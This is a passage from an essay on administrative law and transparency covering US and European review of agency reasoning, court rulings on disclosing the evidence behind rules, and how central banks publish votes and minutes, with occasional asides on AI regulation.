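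Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the explanation adequate, though "by no means a model". He also argued that a change of administration is a perfectly good reason for an agency to reconsider costs and benefits. On that view, an election could partly replace a rationale. The majority's approach seems to me better suited to technical questions, because an election can change how much a government will pay for safety but not how many people will reattach a belt.

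A body can fail this test even when its conclusion may be correct. Nobody held that NHTSA had relied on forbidden factors, because the law allowed it to consider cost, or called its conclusion absurd. In 1984 the department reinstated the automatic protection requirement, but said it would drop it if states covering two thirds of the population made seat belt use compulsory.

### Changing policy

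In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that an agency that reverses itself need not prove the new policy better than the old one, a question *State Farm* had left open. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that even one could count as indecent. Under *Fox*, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy, that the new policy is lawful, and that it has good reasons for a policy it believes to be better. It must explain the change in more detail if the new policy contradicts the factual findings behind the old one, or if people have relied heavily on the old one. *Fox* allows changes like EPA's switch from averaging the soot studies to using the lowest mean, because EPA described the switch and defended it.

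The Court applied the same approach in April 2025 in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. Two companies that had applied to sell flavored e-cigarette liquids complained that the FDA had told applicants one thing in its guidance and then demanded another. Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that the justices unanimously sided with the FDA on most points. Justice Alito described the agency as "feeling its way toward a final stance", but found its decisions consistent enough with its guidance on scientific evidence, product comparisons and enforcement priorities.

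The FDA had also called applicants' plans for keeping the products away from teenagers "critical" and then not looked at them. It argued that this made no difference because it had read similar plans from other firms and still refused them. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, the lower court had used the wrong standard to reject this argument, and the justices sent the question back. The ruling is fairly good news for any regulator in a young field, including one that has to move an AI capability threshold as tests improve. Such a regulator may publicly change its position, provided it acknowledges the change and considers the people who planned around the earlier position.

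### Reasons that nobody believed

The tests described so far take the agency's stated reason at face value, but the Supreme Court did not do so in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask everyone whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court found that the evidence before him could have supported his choice. But internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it until Justice agreed. Chief Justice Roberts, joined on this point by the four liberal justices, called the voting-rights rationale contrived and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department. The government then dropped the question.

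Judges would probably have accepted the rationale in Ross's published memorandum if they had read nothing else. The challengers won because they obtained emails that agencies don't normally put in a rulemaking file, and courts order agencies to produce such material only after a strong showing of bad faith. A pretext is very hard to detect when there is no record of it or the record is secret.

Courts have since become somewhat less trusting. They usually start from a "presumption of regularity", assuming that officials did their work properly. *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) collects cases since January 2025 in which the executive's conduct led judges to depart from that assumption. These findings concern particular conduct in particular lawsuits, and *Department of Commerce* remains the exception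 among challenges to a rationale.

### The comment that EPA didn't answer

An agency can also lose because it did not answer a single objection. The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) concerned ozone that drifts across state lines. EPA rejected the plans of 23 states and replaced them with a single plan of its own. EPA looked for the "knee in the curve", the level of spending beyond which further controls on factories and power plants would improve downwind air very little. Commenters warned that EPA would need to redo its assessment if some states dropped out, since states differ in their industries and existing controls. Other courts then blocked EPA from applying the plan to 12 of the 23 states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions it had meant to address.

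A clause in EPA's final rule kept the plan in force in whichever states remained. The Court held 5–4 that this did not address whether the same controls would still be cost-effective there. "Awareness is not itself an explanation," Justice Gorsuch wrote. EPA published a fuller analysis after the Court heard the case, but the justices would not consider it. They suspended the rule for the challengers while the litigation continued.

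Justice Barrett's dissent argued that the method appeared not to depend on the number of states, and that the objection raised in court was barely visible in the comments. If she was right, the agency lost a major rule for failing to explain why the number of states made no difference. The majority reasonably replied that the government's own lawyer couldn't say for certain that the numbers would be the same with fewer states. Even so, the case should worry anyone who has to answer hundreds of thousands of comments, because a determined litigant can search them afterwards for a point that the agency handled badly, and judges may disagree about whether that point was important.

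### Predictions at the frontier of science

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), decided less than three weeks before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court upheld without dissent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. The Commission had told its licensing boards to use this assumption, although no permanent repository existed and almost nobody could have had good evidence about how one would perform. The Court held that an agency making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science" is entitled to a court's greatest deference.

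The Commission had earned some of that deference by discussing the uncertainty openly, using the assumption for a limited purpose, and partly offsetting it with cautious figures elsewhere in the same calculation. I read the two 1983 cases as compatible. Judges will usually accept an agency's answer to a scientific question that nobody can settle, but not a decision that overlooks such a question.

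A published rationale matters for any threshold set under uncertainty. Suppose a regulator, relying on a few small trials, required extra safeguards for AI models that double a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure. A court would probably accept that threshold if the regulator explained why it chose it, what the trials could not measure, and how it allowed for those gaps. The court would be more likely to object if the regulator had ignored a trial that found no effect, but a judge could discover that omission only if the trial was in the record.

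### The test after 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Supreme Court moved further towards deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A federal board had studied the railway's environmental effects but had not examined in detail the effects of the drilling and refining it would encourage. The D.C. Circuit found the study deficient, but the justices reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The majority wrote that the central principle of review in such cases "can be stated in a word: Deference", as quoted in an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

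The reach of this ruling is disputed. It concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not dictate what they do about them. Jessica Wentz, in Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), reads it fairly narrowly. Courts still have to ask whether the final decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained", and the board had explained that it had no power over drilling and could not refuse to carry oil. The three liberal justices reached the same result without the extra deference. On this reading, *Seven County* is consistent with *Ohio*. The board had explained why it left the drilling out and EPA had not explained why its figures would hold, though a sceptic could answer that industry won both cases.

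The *State Farm* test has survived these cases, but a growing question is whether courts may apply it. *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (National Law Review, July 2026) highlights recent decisions that were decided on preliminary issues, such as whether a court may review the action. The Supreme Court ruled on such an issue on 25 June 2026, after the Secretary of Homeland Security ended temporary protection from deportation for Syrians and Haitians and some of them sued under the Administrative Procedure Act. The law firm Dorsey (2026) reports that the Court held that the statute on temporary protection bars courts from hearing any claims except constitutional ones. Under such a statute, no court could set a decision aside for the flaws on the *State Farm* list, even if the official's explanation had all of them.

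The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets judges strike down a rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If judges could protect only the people who sued, a badly reasoned rule might still bind everyone else.

None of the Supreme Court decisions discussed here concerns a rationale that officials drafted with AI. Under existing doctrine, the drafting tool would probably matter little in itself. An agency that adopts a draft makes its reasons the agency's own under *Chenery*, as it would if a junior lawyer had written it, and courts rarely ask how an official came to sign it. If the software invented a study, the explanation would fail for lack of support in the record. I am more concerned about well-written drafts, because part of the case for tolerating insincere reasons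 was that a made-up explanation tends to have flaws that critics can find. Software that can write a fluent defence of any decision and a plausible reply to every comment would make such flaws rarer without making the official any more thoughtful.

### The European duty

The European duty to give reasons applies to more acts than the American one but usually demands less detail. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union imposes it even on laws that the European Parliament and the Council pass together, whereas Congress does not owe the courts a statement of reasons. But European courts do not require a reply to every objection, so an EU body in EPA's position in *Ohio* might well have won. Mashaw quotes the legal scholar Francesca Bignami, who explains that the statement must be complete enough for people to tell whether the administration followed the law or whether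 they need to sue.

European judges are stricter about individual decisions that depend on expertise. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to be exempted from customs duty on a Japanese electron microscope it had imported. The European Commission refused because it believed a European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The Court of Justice held that the more discretion an authority has in complex technical matters, the more important procedural guarantees become. The authority must examine all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned, and give adequate reasons. The Court struck down the refusal because the Commission had relied on a group of experts without making sure they had the knowledge to judge the microscope, had not heard the university, and had not properly explained why the two instruments were equivalent.

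The Court of Justice accepts a broad account of the situation and the aims as sufficient reasons for a general measure. It applied this standard in *Weiss* (2018), a dispute over the European Central Bank's bond purchases. In 2015 the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area had begun buying government bonds, eventually worth over €2 trillion, to bring inflation back up towards 2%. A group of Germans complained that this was economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to governments. The Court upheld the programme. It found the reasons sufficient after reading the formal decisions together with press releases, the ECB president's statements to journalists, and the published accounts of meetings. On the substance, it looked only for a manifest error.

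On 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow that ruling, which it called incomprehensible. Its main complaint was that the ECB had explained why buying bonds would raise inflation but had not shown that it had weighed this benefit against the side effects for savers, house prices, public debt and firms that cheap credit was keeping in business. The judges gave the ECB up to three months to demonstrate such a weighing. If it did not, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part in the purchases.

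The ECB answers to the Court of Justice, not to national courts, and it did not want to appear to obey one. Its Governing Council discussed the programme's benefits and side effects at its June 2020 meeting and published an account of the discussion. It also allowed the Bundesbank to pass non-public documents to the German government and parliament. In July the Bundestag voted that it was satisfied, and the Bundesbank stayed in the programme. In 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected attempts to enforce its judgment further. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany for defying the Court of Justice and closed them at the end of that year.

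The German judges had identified a real gap in the reasoning, much like NHTSA's silence on airbags. Still, I have some sympathy with the many lawyers who thought the judges had damaged the authority of EU law to extract a few pages of explanation, and the bond purchases went on as before. The settlement is also a rare case in which a body published its main argument but showed some of the supporting documents only to elected politicians. German citizens had to trust the Bundestag's assessment of papers they could not read, and the Bundestag had its own reasons to want the dispute over.

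### What review does to rules

Agencies usually win in court. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, examined federal appeal court decisions on whether EPA and the National Labor Relations Board had acted arbitrarily, and found that judges voted to uphold the agency about 64% of the time. Most agency decisions never reach a judge. Columbia Law School cites a study by John Ruple and Kayla Race which found that opponents challenged only about one in 450 decisions under the National Environmental Policy Act in court from 2001 to 2013.

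Miles and Sunstein also found that judges' politics mattered. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents upheld 72% of the agency decisions the study classed as liberal but only 55% of the conservative ones. Republican appointees upheld 58% of the liberal decisions and 72% of the conservative ones. The gaps were wider when all three judges on a panel were appointed by presidents of the same party. Some of the difference may reflect honest disagreement about which omissions are important, as in *Ohio*, and many votes went against the judge's presumed sympathies. Still, a gap of 14 to 17 percentage points is large for a test that is supposed to leave policy to the agency. A regulator can't know which judges will review its decision, so it has reason to write its explanation for the least sympathetic ones.

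Writing rationales for the courts takes agencies time, and many scholars have claimed that this has badly slowed, or "ossified", rule-making. Rubin (2003), in *It's Time to Make the Administrative Procedure Act Administrative*, cites some critics who believe the Act's requirements keep agencies from doing their jobs and others who believe it controls agencies too little. He thinks both groups are right, because the Act imposes the wrong rules on some activities and none on others.

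Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim about delay in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using data on federal rules from 1983 to 2006. Agencies issued many rules and often finished them fairly quickly. Procedural constraints did not seem to slow them much, and under many circumstances were associated with faster completion. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990, a period that covers the growth of judicial review, and again found little sign of a serious or widespread slowdown.

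These results are strong evidence against the broad claim that giving reasons brings regulation to a halt. They are weaker evidence about the few expensive, contested rules that attract lawsuits, because an average over thousands of routine rules can easily hide what happens to those few. They also leave out rules that an agency never proposed. Mashaw and David Harfst, in their history of NHTSA, found that after early defeats in court the agency largely turned from writing new safety standards to recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend before a judge.

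## Disclosing the evidence behind a rule

A judge who reads only an agency's explanation can tell whether it is coherent, but not whether the measurements in it are right. In 1971 EPA limited the dust from new cement plants to 0.30 pounds for every ton of raw material fed to the kiln. The law required a limit that plants could achieve, and EPA relied mainly on tests at one kiln in Pennsylvania, including a run that it recorded at 0.202 pounds. This argument was hard to fault without the details of the tests. When one manufacturer finally got them, it gave them to Ralph Striker, an engineer who had designed emission controls for cement plants. He called the figure "grossly erroneous" and put the true one at about 0.404. If he was right, the kiln EPA used to show that the limit was achievable had exceeded it by about a third.

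Nobody could have raised this during the comment period, because EPA had published only a brief summary of the results. The details came out in April 1972, four months after EPA adopted the limit. By then EPA had also disclosed that a second kiln's result had exceeded the proposed limit until a revised measuring method brought it under 0.3. The revised method may well have been better, but a reader who sees only the final number can't know that it depended on a choice of method.

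### What an agency must release, and when

After manufacturers sued, the D.C. Circuit held in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) that an agency may not base a rule on critical data that it keeps to itself. The agency should generally disclose the basis of a rule when it proposes the rule. If a statutory deadline makes that impractical, it should release the information as it becomes available and take comments even after the rule is final.

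The judges had already sent the matter back once so that EPA could consider Striker's analysis, but EPA had merely added it to the file. Now they sent it back again for an answer, without suspending the dust limit. They also required objectors who point to a sampling mistake to show why it might have changed the result.

The consequences were harsher in the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977). To prevent botulism, the FDA had told processors to heat nearly all hot-smoked fish to 180°F for 30 minutes, or to 150°F if the fish was saltier. Nova Scotia, whose whitefish had not caused a case of botulism in some 56 years, wrote that such heat would completely destroy certain fish. The FDA did not answer that comment or disclose the research it was relying on. The research emerged only when the government took the company to court, where the parties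 had to reconstruct the record from the FDA's files and its staff's memories.

The company then objected that researchers had injected ground fish with millions of spores, far more than occur in nature. The trial judge refused to hear this evidence, and the appeal judges agreed with him, because courts review a rule on the record that the agency had. The company therefore couldn't criticise the research before the FDA made the rule, because it hadn't seen the research, and was too late to do so afterwards. The appeal judges considered the FDA's failure to disclose the research "akin to rejecting comment altogether."

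The judges could not reopen the comment period in an enforcement case, so they held the rule invalid for whitefish that was not vacuum-packed. All eight recorded cases of botulism from hot-smoked whitefish had involved vacuum packs, which the industry had since abandoned. The judges ruled against the FDA largely because it had not disclosed its evidence and had ignored an obvious objection. They did not find that the temperatures it set were wrong.

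### Studies with parts blacked out

Releasing only part of a study can mislead readers more than releasing none of it. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wrote rules for internet service over power lines, which leak radio signals. It judged the risk to licensed radio users to be low and cited its own field tests. The American Radio Relay League, which represents amateur radio operators, had asked for the studies. Two months after adopting the rules, the FCC released five of them but blacked out parts of some pages. It said the missing parts were preliminary results and staff opinions on which it had not relied. But it left some headings visible, including "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL", which refers to power-line broadband in a band that amateurs use.

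In *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit read the redacted passages in private. It found summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and analysis of the methods, and ordered the FCC to publish the studies in full and take comments. An agency may explain why part of a study doesn't persuade it, but it may not show the public only the parts it likes. The League had to show only that it would have had something useful to say about the missing material, not that the rule was wrong, and the headings helped it show this. The League, known as ARRL, says it had to file another freedom-of-information request to get the complete studies even after the ruling.

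The judges called their decision narrow because the FCC had relied on the studies and had claimed confidentiality only for its internal deliberations. Judge Tatel, who agreed with the order, noted that an agency can keep a staff study out of the record by not relying on it. An agency with two studies could presumably publish the convenient one and withhold the other. Courts have sometimes ordered agencies to add internal documents about their experts' views to the record, but a challenger first has to suspect that such documents exist.

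A second dispute in the case shows what critics can do when they have the evidence. The FCC assumed that the signals lose 40 decibels each time the distance from the line grows tenfold. The League submitted three studies by the FCC's British counterpart suggesting that 20 might be closer. The 20-decibel difference is a factor of ten in field strength, so at ten times the measuring distance the signal could be ten times as strong as the FCC assumed. The FCC replied that it had received no new information that "would provide a convincing argument" for a change. The majority told it to address the studies or choose another figure.

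### Kavanaugh's objection

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the deferential *Seven County* opinion as a Supreme Court justice, accepted the disclosure order only because earlier decisions bound him. He found nothing about releasing data in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Besides the statement of basis and purpose, the section requires only a notice describing the proposal or its subject and an opportunity to comment. In his view, *Portland Cement* came from a period when the D.C. Circuit was inventing procedures, a practice the Supreme Court ended in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), which barred courts from demanding more than section 553 does. He accepted that disclosure might sometimes be good policy, but he thought that additions like this one had made a "simple and speedy" process slow and difficult.

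The majority answered that it was enforcing the right to comment, which is in the statute's text, rather than adding a new step. Tatel offered a different basis, Section 706, which requires courts to review "the whole record". He argued that the record is not whole if parts of a study are missing. This argument is harder to dismiss on Kavanaugh's own terms, but it achieves less, because the court and the litigants get the evidence only after the agency has made the rule.

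Kavanaugh is probably right that someone reading only the text of section 553 would not find a duty to publish data. A right to comment without seeing the data would still be useful to people with knowledge of their own, such as fish smokers who know what heat does to whitefish, but almost useless to anyone who wanted to contest the agency's science. If the Supreme Court adopted his view, many rules made under the Administrative Procedure Act would lose a protection that rests on precedent alone. The soot limit would keep its public docket because the Clean Air Act requires one.

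### A working copy of the model

English judges had more freedom because they develop the requirements of a fair consultation themselves. NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, relies on economic models to estimate what a drug costs for each year of good-quality life it adds. In the late 2000s, NICE generally accepted a cost of up to about £20,000 and seldom went above £30,000, so a modest change in a model could determine whether patients got a drug.

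In *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008), Eisai challenged guidance restricting the use of an Alzheimer's drug it sold. NICE had given the company a read-only copy of its model. Eisai could see the formulas but could not change an assumption and see how the result changed, so it could not test whether the result depended on a single doubtful figure.

NICE argued that the university group that built the model held it in confidence, and that releasing a working version would add two to three months to the process. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. The Secretary of State had commissioned and paid for the model for this purpose, and nothing in the contract prevented disclosure. On the delay, Lord Justice Richards wrote that courts should be "very slow" to let administrative considerations stand in the way of fairness. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept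 court ruling* reports that the court gave all consulted parties 42 days with a working copy. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE failed to get a further appeal and accepted that it must release working models on request.

The High Court's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009) involved evidence that was genuinely confidential. NICE's model for osteoporosis drugs used unpublished equations for predicting fractures, which belonged to Professor John Kanis. He had given them to the lead modeller in return for a signed promise to keep them secret, though neither man could later find his copy. Even the NICE committee that made the recommendations did not see the model. Blacking out the equations would not have protected them, because a competent reader could have worked them out from the numbers in the model's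 remaining cells.

Sir Michael Rawlins, NICE's chairman, argued that refusing all confidential evidence would harm patients, because companies and researchers have often published very little about a new drug when NICE has to judge it. Mr Justice Holman accepted that NICE may promise confidentiality in exceptional cases, if the material is important enough and NICE has tried hard to get permission to disclose it. The promise should cover as little as possible, and NICE must keep seeking permission after making it.

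NICE failed on the last point. Kanis had offered "in principle" to make his algorithms available and asked to meet the chief executive. The chief executive replied with his telephone number in a letter that was lost in the post, and he never arranged a meeting. An internal email had proposed asking once more, with little hope of success, so that NICE would formally have done "our duty". By the time of the hearing, Kanis was willing to let named people from each consulted organisation see the data if they promised to keep it confidential.

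### A disclosure rule that weakens the regulator

Outsiders in these cases used disclosure to test a regulator's evidence, but in January 2021 EPA's leadership used it to restrict the evidence the agency could choose. Two weeks before a change of president, EPA finalised a rule that required it to give less weight to studies whose underlying data were not public, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program explains. According to E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule*, the rule favoured studies that disclosed their dose-response data, which relate the measured amount of a pollutant to its effect on health. Such data often come from people's medical records.

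The rule did not last a month. Environmental groups sued, and Brian Morris, a federal judge in Montana, held that EPA had illegally fast-tracked the rule and wrongly classed it as internal procedure, according to *Committee Members Celebrate Vacating of EPA Rule to Censor Science* (Office of Rep. Suzanne Bonamici, 2021). By then EPA had new leaders, who asked him to strike the rule down. He did so on 1 February without opposition (Campbell and Hutton, *Court Grants EPA's Motion to Vacate and Remand Final Rule*, 2021). No court therefore decided whether an agency may discount a sound study because its data are private.

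Supporters of the rule could fairly have cited *Portland Cement*. Striker found a possible error of 100% that nobody outside EPA could have found without the data, and peer reviewers can miss such errors too. But EPA already had the cement tests in its files. Universities usually hold medical data and have promised the participants privacy, and EPA can't publish what it doesn't hold. The D.C. Circuit recognised this difference in *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (2002), which allowed EPA to rely on published soot studies without obtaining the raw data.

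Publishing the data from a small, badly designed trial doesn't make the trial reliable. A careful study that followed thousands of people for decades may have to keep their records closed. Discounting closed studies sounds neutral but would tend to produce weaker limits on pollutants, because evidence that a pollutant harms people depends on medical records much more than evidence about the cost of controlling it does.

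A study's findings can be reproduced without publishing its data. In the 1990s critics attacked two large American studies of soot and mortality because the researchers would not release the participants' data. The Health Effects Institute, which EPA and the motor industry fund, arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the data in confidence. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. This meant sceptics had to trust the team instead of the original researchers or EPA.

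### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

President Trump returned to the subject on 23 May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which begins from the claim that most researchers see a crisis of reproducibility. It directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, but allows for policies that protect personal and confidential business information. Staff need written approval from the head of the agency to withhold such models under the freedom-of-information exemption for internal deliberations, which the FCC had invoked. In these respects the order is closer to *Eisai* than to the 2021 rule.

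Enforcement is more contentious. The order revoked Biden-era integrity policies that aimed to limit political interference in research, and it puts a "senior appointee" in each agency in charge of enforcing the new ones, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, replied that appointees who represent the public should direct publicly funded research, the American Institute of Physics reports. His argument has some force for choosing what to fund, but much less for deciding whether a finding is sound.

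Agencies' responses so far have been mixed. AIP found that their plans generally build on existing programmes. STM's *Agencies start to release 'Gold Standard Science' approaches* reports that EPA reinstated its 2012 integrity policy, and in September 2026 EPA published a progress report, *Implementation of Gold Standard Science*. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, a critical account by an advocacy group, reports that in June 2025 the federal agency for oceans and weather shut climate.gov, its main website explaining climate science to the public, and put up a banner citing compliance with the order. That banner is hard to reconcile with an order about openness. An appointee who can dismiss a study as falling short of the gold standard should at least have to publish the reasons, so that the study's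 authors can answer them.

### Evidence that is private but not dangerous

American courts have said little about how to handle confidential evidence. The Second Circuit mentioned exceptions for trade secrets and national security but did not need to apply them in the whitefish case. *Servier* gives more guidance. Suppose a regulator set an AI capability threshold using a developer's unpublished test scores. Following Mr Justice Holman's approach, the regulator would first ask whether it needed the scores and whether the developer would agree to publish them. If the developer refused, the regulator would promise to protect only what was truly sensitive, publish the rest along with its method, and keep asking for consent. It would also press the developer to let named experts for the other affected parties examine the scores under a promise of secrecy.

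This arrangement favours organisations that can afford experts, and everyone else has to rely on what those experts are allowed to report. It also carries a risk of leaks, which is usually bearable for commercial secrets. If one of Servier's experts had passed on the fracture equations, for example, Kanis could have sued for his losses. A leaked medical record is worse because money can't make it private again. That is a good reason to remove names from the data reanalysts receive and to let fewer people see it.

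## Publishing votes, minutes and dissent

Members of a committee can read the same evidence and still disagree about which number it supports. If they publish only a single rationale for the number they chose, outsiders can't tell whether everyone agreed or one vote settled it. Outsiders can learn this from records of votes and debate, and central banks keep some of the fullest. A rate-setting committee, like a regulator setting a soot limit, picks a number on uncertain evidence under a mandate from elected politicians, although an interest rate is not a general rule in the way a soot limit is. The committee sets rates about eight times a year, so researchers can compare many decisions by the same people before and after a change in what the public can see.

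### What four central banks publish

| | With the decision | Weeks later | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Minutes with each member's vote and reasons | | Transcript of the final part of the meeting, after eight years |
| Federal Reserve | Short statement with the vote | Minutes with named votes but unnamed views | Full transcripts, after about five years |
| European Central Bank | Statement and press conference | Account of the arguments, without votes or names | Minutes, after 30 years |
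| Reserve Bank of Australia | Statement with the number of votes on each side | Minutes with both sides' arguments, without names | |

The Bank of England Act 1998 gave a nine-member Monetary Policy Committee the power to set interest rates and required the Bank to publish minutes within six weeks, including how each member voted. In practice the Bank published them after about two weeks. In 2014 it asked Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, to review its approach, and since August 2015 it has released the minutes with the decision.

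The minutes named the voters but mostly pooled their arguments, so readers often couldn't tell which members on the same side held which reasons. In November 2025 the Bank added a paragraph for each member. In *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, the Bank's governor, Bailey (2025), presented this as part of its response to a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

Nineteen officials debate interest rates in the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee, but only 12 vote at any one time. The minutes appear three weeks after each meeting and attribute opinions to "many" or "some" participants. In June 2026 the committee voted unanimously to hold rates at 3.5–3.75%, but the minutes recorded disagreements that the vote did not show. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the minutes, a handful of participants saw a case for raising rates at once but went along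 with the decision, and the rest disagreed about where rates should be by December.

The Fed releases its meeting transcripts a calendar year at a time. According to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*, it released all the 2010 transcripts in January 2016, about six years after the January meeting and about five years after the December one.

These practices may change under Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve. On 17 June 2026 he announced a wide-ranging review of how the Fed works (Derby 2026, *Fed’s Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations*). Its task forces will consider the minutes, transcripts, published forecasts and press conference, and Warsh expected their recommendations by the end of the year (American Banker, *'We have a task force for that'*). Their members include academics and company executives (Halaschak 2026, *Academics and CEOs dominate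 Fed advisory boards*).

The committee had already cut its statement that month from the usual 300–400 words to 130, though it kept the vote tally (American Banker's *Talk less, smile more*). A shorter statement makes the minutes more important for following the committee's thinking, unless the Fed cuts those too. But Warsh can't easily silence his colleagues. Officials other than the chair have given speeches increasingly often over the past few decades (Campbell 2026, *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits*), and they give those speeches under their own names.

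The European Central Bank (ECB) started later and publishes less. It released no record of its rate-setting meetings until 2015, when it began publishing accounts about four weeks after each meeting. The June 2020 account helped end the dispute with Germany's Constitutional Court.

The Reserve Bank of Australia began publishing its board's votes in July 2025, as an independent review had recommended two years earlier. The government and the bank had been leaning towards an unattributed count whenever the board did not reach consensus, according to The Star's *RBA leans towards publishing policy votes* (2025), a month before the change. When members agree, the statement records that the decision was unanimous. In March 2026 the board voted five to four to raise its rate by a quarter of a point, the narrowest split since the counts began. Governor Michele Bullock told reporters that all nine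 members thought another rise was needed and differed only over timing, Shepparton News reports. Five wanted to act before a jump in energy prices fed into inflation, and four preferred to wait. The bank did not disclose how she voted.

### What a vote reveals about the next decision

A split vote may show which way a committee is leaning. Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, measured the lean with a number she called the skew, the mean of the members' preferred rates minus the rate the committee chose:

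skew = (sum of members' preferred rates ÷ number of members) − rate decided

A negative skew means that members on average wanted a lower rate than the committee set. Gerlach-Kristen found that the Bank of England's voting record helped predict its next rate changes. The record still helped after she accounted for market expectations, as measured by money-market rates and interest-rate futures, so the votes did more than repeat what traders already knew. Expectations also seemed to adjust to the voting record, suggesting that traders learned something from it.

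At the Bank's November 2025 meeting, for example, five members voted to keep the rate at 4% and four to cut it to 3.75%. The mean of their preferred rates was (5 × 4 + 4 × 3.75) ÷ 9, or about 3.89%, so the skew was about −0.11 percentage points. Two months earlier the vote had been 7–2 (Bank of England, *Bank Rate maintained at 4%*, 2025), which gives a skew of only −0.06. Most economists had expected a 6–3 vote in November, according to Reuters. After the announcement, market prices implied a chance of about 70% that the Bank would cut the rate in December (Scotiabank, 2025).

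The new paragraphs gave readers information that the vote count could not. The analyst Davis (2025), in *BoE Review*, read all nine and concluded that only Bailey had found the decision close. Bailey had written that he wanted to confirm that the slowdown in inflation would last. Davis thought the other eight members would almost certainly vote the same way again, so the December decision would depend on Bailey, the governor. On 18 December Bailey switched sides and the committee cut the rate to 3.75%, again by 5–4.

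One success is weak evidence, especially as the government's budget and two sets of inflation figures were due between the meetings. The table below shows the formula applied to six consecutive meetings. It uses the vote counts in Energy EXCH's *UK MPC Official Bank Rate Votes* and assumes that everyone in the minority wanted a rate a quarter of a percentage point away from the one chosen.

| Meeting | Preferred rates | Rate decided | Skew | Next decision |
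|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7 for 4%, 2 for 3.75% | 4% | −0.06 | No change |
| November 2025 | 5 for 4%, 4 for 3.75% | 4% | −0.11 | Cut to 3.75% |
| December 2025 | 5 for 3.75%, 4 for 4% | 3.75% | +0.11 | No change |
| February 2026 | 5 for 3.75%, 4 for 3.5% | 3.75% | −0.11 | No change |
| March 2026 | 9 for 3.75% | 3.75% | 0 | No change |
| April 2026 | 8 for 3.75%, 1 for 4% | 3.75% | +0.03 | No change |

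The committee moved in the direction of the skew only once in these months, and never against it. The February vote had the same skew as the November one, but at the next meeting the committee voted unanimously to hold. Between the February meeting and the next, a conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices, and markets stopped expecting cuts from several central banks, including the Bank of England, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2026).

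The formula failed more clearly in Australia. The 5–4 vote of March 2026 also had a skew of −0.11, since four members wanted a rate a quarter of a point lower, but in May the board raised the rate again, by 8–1. The four members had wanted to delay a rise in March rather than avoid one, and the skew is the same in either case. The difference was clear from the minutes and Bullock's explanation. Gerlach-Kristen found a tendency over many meetings, and at any one meeting the news or the members' reasons can easily matter more than the vote count.

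A published vote split is useful to people bound by a rule even when it predicts poorly. A firm that has to invest to meet a new limit would want to know whether the committee adopted it 9–0 or 5–4, because a 5–4 decision could be reversed if one member changed their mind or was replaced.

### Transcripts that nobody expected

Publishing the whole debate might be more useful than publishing only the votes, but people may stop saying what they think if they know the public will read their words. This is hard to test because researchers normally have no record of what people said when they thought nobody would read it, though the Federal Reserve accidentally created one.

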